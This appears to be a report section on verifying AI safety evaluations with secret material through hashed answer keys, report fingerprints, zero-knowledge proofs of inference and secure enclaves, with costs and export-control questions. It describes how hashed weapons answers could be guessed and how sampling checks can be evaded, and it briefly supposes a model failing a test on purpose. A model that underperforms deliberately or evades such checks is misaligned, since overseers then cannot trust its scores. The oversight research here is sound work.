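A human reviewer who vouches for secret evidence has to read it, so one more person knows the secret, and everyone else has to trust that person. Since 2023, researchers have proposed techniques that reduce one or both of these problems. A developer can publish a scrambled answer key or a fingerprint of a secret report, prove mathematically that a model gave certain answers, or run a secret test inside sealed hardware.

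All of these use a hash function, a calculation that turns any text or file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the input. To check passwords, websites store only the hash of each password, then hash whatever the user types and compare the two.

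### Hashed answer keys

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, applied the password method to tests of dangerous knowledge. An ordinary public benchmark on biological weapons would be a handbook, because it would print each question next to the right answer. In a hashmark, anyone can read the questions, but the answers appear only as hashes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Several experts write questions and answers in their own fields. They hash each answer together with its question and send the auditor the questions and the hashes.
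2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they feel confident about and return those answers as hashes too.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.
5. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the model's answers in the same way and counts the matches.

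The auditor can tell whether the experts agree without learning their answers, because identical answers to a question produce identical hashes. Each hash includes the question so that an attacker has to hash a long list of chemical names again for every question, instead of hashing it once and looking up every answer in it.

An attacker can still guess answers, so Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function. If each guess takes one second, one processor can try 10,000 plausible answers in under three hours but would need about 32,000 years to try a trillion. An attacker with 10,000 processors could try the 10,000 answers in one second and the trillion in a little over three years.

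Bricman suggests settings under which each hash takes about a minute on one processor core. At that rate, checking 1,000 answers takes about 17 hours, a minor burden for a developer. But someone trying to guess the answers could test 10,000 guesses in only about a week.

Hashing protects short answers poorly, but the method requires them. Two experts who describe the same procedure in slightly different words produce different hashes, so each question must have one exact answer, such as the standard name of a substance. Language models make these answers even easier to guess. If a mediocre model ranks the right answer among its hundred most likely, an attacker who tests one guess per second can find it in under two minutes and confirm it by the matching hash.

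The readable questions are also an attention hazard, because they can point people to sensitive topics. Bricman considers hiding the sensitive questions among many harmless ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If a tenth of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90 percent and still get every sensitive question wrong.

Bricman acknowledges that nothing stops a developer from lying about its score, so a hashmark is most useful to an honest developer without its own weapons experts. Bricman's paper does not describe trying a hashmark on a model, and a public test of less dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP, seems more practical for most purposes.

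### Fingerprints of unpublished reports

A company can use a hash to show that it hasn't changed a secret document. When it releases a redacted report, it also publishes the hash of the complete version. If officials later obtain the original, they can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. Changing even one score would produce a different hash. Hashing a report takes less than a second, whatever the size of the model it describes.

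The company should add a long random number to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, if the only unknown in a redacted sentence were a whole-number percentage, a reader could hash all 101 possible versions and find the one that matched.

With a single hash, the company has to show a reviewer the whole document or nothing. A hash tree avoids this. The company hashes each transcript separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it publishes. To prove that a particular transcript was among the original 1,000, it shows that transcript and about ten hashes, one for each round of pairing. A reviewer could then pick transcripts at random, and the company couldn't substitute harmless ones.

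If companies published a fingerprint of each unredacted original at release, it would strengthen California's rule that developers keep those originals for five years. An official who asks for an original under that rule has no easy way to tell whether the text has changed since release. The fingerprint would let the official check, and publishing it would reveal nothing about the text.

Reed and colleagues complained that no model report stated what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. A developer that considers its decision thresholds sensitive could also publish a hash of them before testing and show the text to a reviewer afterwards. The reviewer would then know that the company hadn't changed the thresholds after seeing the scores.

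A dishonest company might hash three versions of a report and later produce whichever suited it. A public log with one entry per report would prevent this. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such a log to record hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, along with the result. But a false report can be hashed as easily as a true one, so someone still has to read it.

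### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret facts behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed using such proofs for benchmark scores. The company first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model on the benchmark questions. Software translates the calculation into a large set of equations that hold only if the computer carried out every step correctly. The software then produces a proof that the equations hold, which anyone can check against the commitment without seeing the weights.

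In this version the questions are public, so the proof keeps the model secret but not the test. A company could in principle commit to secret questions as well and prove a score on a test the public never sees. But the company would still see the questions because it runs the model, so the method can't prevent contamination.

Grading can also be hard to prove. On a multiple-choice test, the company only has to prove that the model's letter matches the key. If a second AI model grades long answers, the company also has to prove the grading model's work. It can't prove a human grader's judgment.

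Until recently, these methods were too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one earlier system took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Another took 986 seconds to prepare and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that lets a provider prove that a particular model produced a given response. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, that FlashProve hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion parameters. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

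FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens of text at a time, and by default each proof covers only the next token. That could work for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is one letter, but a long weapons-planning task wouldn't fit.

Sable can prove whole replies of up to 16,384 tokens. On one GPU, Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. A test with 1,000 questions of that length would take about 26 hours and cost $64. However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for open models, but an evaluator with enough hardware can already test those directly.

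Both systems prove the behaviour of a modified copy of the model, because the proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the workload. Solberg's copy of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. On two other Qwen models, scores on a general-knowledge test stayed within 1.6 points of the original, so the change would probably have little effect on short-answer benchmark results. On a long task, however, one different token can change the model's later steps.

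Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a proof about a copy doesn't cover the model that customers use. Song's alternative checks random samples of the real calculation. At the default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass. The check may be strict enough to catch a provider that secretly switches to a cheaper model, but it is too loose to support a safety claim.

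*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another sampling method, which takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof. It achieves this speed by revealing some of the model's weights, so a company that keeps its model secret is unlikely to want it.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can keep the test questions from the developer, unlike a proof that the developer produces alone. Evaluators want the questions hidden to prevent contamination. Developers refuse to hand over their weights, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes as costing tens of millions of dollars to produce and as a national-security concern.

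A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer that the computer's owner can't look inside. The maker of the chip builds secret numbers into it, and the chip uses its own keys to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also signs a hash of the software running in the enclave. Two organisations that distrust each other can compare this hash with the hash of the software they agreed on, and send their secrets only if the two match.

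*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side put a real secret at risk. The process took 28 minutes. The transfers and computing took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code.

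*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge, used a newer model in 2025, a compressed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks in an Amazon enclave. The enclave had no GPU, which made the test about a hundred times slower than usual and raised the cost of 100,000 tokens from 12 cents on an ordinary GPU to $5.80, a factor of about 48. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but that matches only the switch to an ordinary processor, before the enclave roughly doubled the cost. The researchers expected a GPU version to reduce the overhead to about five times.

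Readers of such an audit have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves before. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which result to believe. But then a single broken enclave could leak both the model and the test. For a weapons test, that risk outweighs the benefit because a leaked answer key can't be made secret again.

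The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026, when Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a benchmark organisation. They covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other harms, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the general method:

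1. Either side rents an enclave. The only extra power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the signed hash of the enclave's software.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the test code.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. If some of the code is secret, a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out.
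5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whomever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses, and the evaluators never saw the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The report on the trial gives no scores, so readers learned that the method can work but not how dangerous the model is.

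The protection depended on trusting companies as well as on cryptography. An enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against its users. In this trial the cloud company was Google, the company AVERI was trying to hide its questions from. Google's services also signed and verified the report identifying the software that was running. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it, but AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Renting the enclave from a company with no stake in the result would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

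Computing is no longer the main burden. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5 percent, from an earlier NVIDIA article, and found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. Model size is a harder problem because the largest models need many linked GPUs, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. According to the 2024 trial's report, the timing of traffic between linked enclaves could leak information about a model.

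More organisations may try this. NIST has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on private evaluations, which it expects to use in developing voluntary standards.

AVERI's staff decrypted the model's outputs and graded them by hand, so dangerous answers would still have reached the evaluator. To release only a score, software in the enclave would have to grade the answers, and nobody would read the transcripts. The enclave should also release the number of refusals, the number of attempts and the margin of error, since a percentage alone can mislead. The two sides would also have to limit repeat runs. If a developer could change one answer and run the test again, a rise or fall in the score would reveal whether the new answer was right.

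| Technique | Who learns what | Whom one still has to trust | Computing cost | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed answer key | Everyone sees the questions; only the experts know the answers | The developer, to report its score honestly | About a minute per answer at Bricman's settings | None in Bricman's paper |
| Report fingerprint | Nobody learns anything until the company shows the original | The company, to have written a true report | Less than a second | Any; the model doesn't matter |
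| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer sees everything; others see the statement it proves | The designers of the proof system and its software | About 70 to 95 times a normal run for FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters), for replies and not a test score |
| Secure hardware | The developer doesn't see the questions; the evaluator doesn't see the weights | The chip maker and the cloud company | Under 5 percent extra on a suitable GPU | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size not published) |

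### A valid proof of a poor test

Fingerprints, proofs and enclaves can confirm a model's score on a secret test, but they can't show whether the score is a good measure of the model's danger. Suppose a developer proves that its model answered 12 of 100 questions correctly on a secret biology test. The proof could be valid even if the questions covered trivia that no attacker needs, the elicitation was weak, or the model failed on purpose.

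Experts therefore still have to judge whether the questions measure real danger and whether the elicitation was adequate. They could do part of this before the test is run. A trusted biologist could read and approve the questions and the test code, then publish a hash of both. An enclave could then show that it ran exactly that version.

Elicitation is harder to approve in advance because good testers change their prompts and tools as they learn how a model behaves. If every change took the 28 minutes of the 2024 trial, ten changes would take almost five hours. Testers in a hurry would probably try fewer approaches, and the score would then understate what the model can do. Testers would do better to explore openly with a trusted reviewer and use the enclave only for the final run.

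### Whether a score or a proof counts as an export

The definitions in the EAR and the ITAR suggest that a developer could often avoid export control by sharing only a score or a proof, though the question is unsettled and Google's report on its trial doesn't discuss it. Both definitions cover information that someone needs to make or use a controlled item. A score of 40 percent doesn't help anyone produce a pathogen, and a proof that reveals only that score shouldn't either.

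The argument is weaker when a foreign recipient can get more than the score. If a short answer is controlled information and a foreign reader can recover it from its hash in three hours, officials might see little difference between publishing the hash and publishing the answer. In an arrangement like AVERI's, a foreign grader who read a controlled passage would receive it just as if the developer had emailed it. Uploading a controlled question set to an enclave in another country might also be an export, even if nobody there could read it.

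The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models treated access to a model as an export. If officials took the same view of enclave testing, they might require a licence for a foreign institute to test a controlled model, even if the institute received only a number. A developer could ask BIS for an advisory opinion before its next trial. The opinion would be more useful if BIS published it, as it did with its advice on cloud computing.
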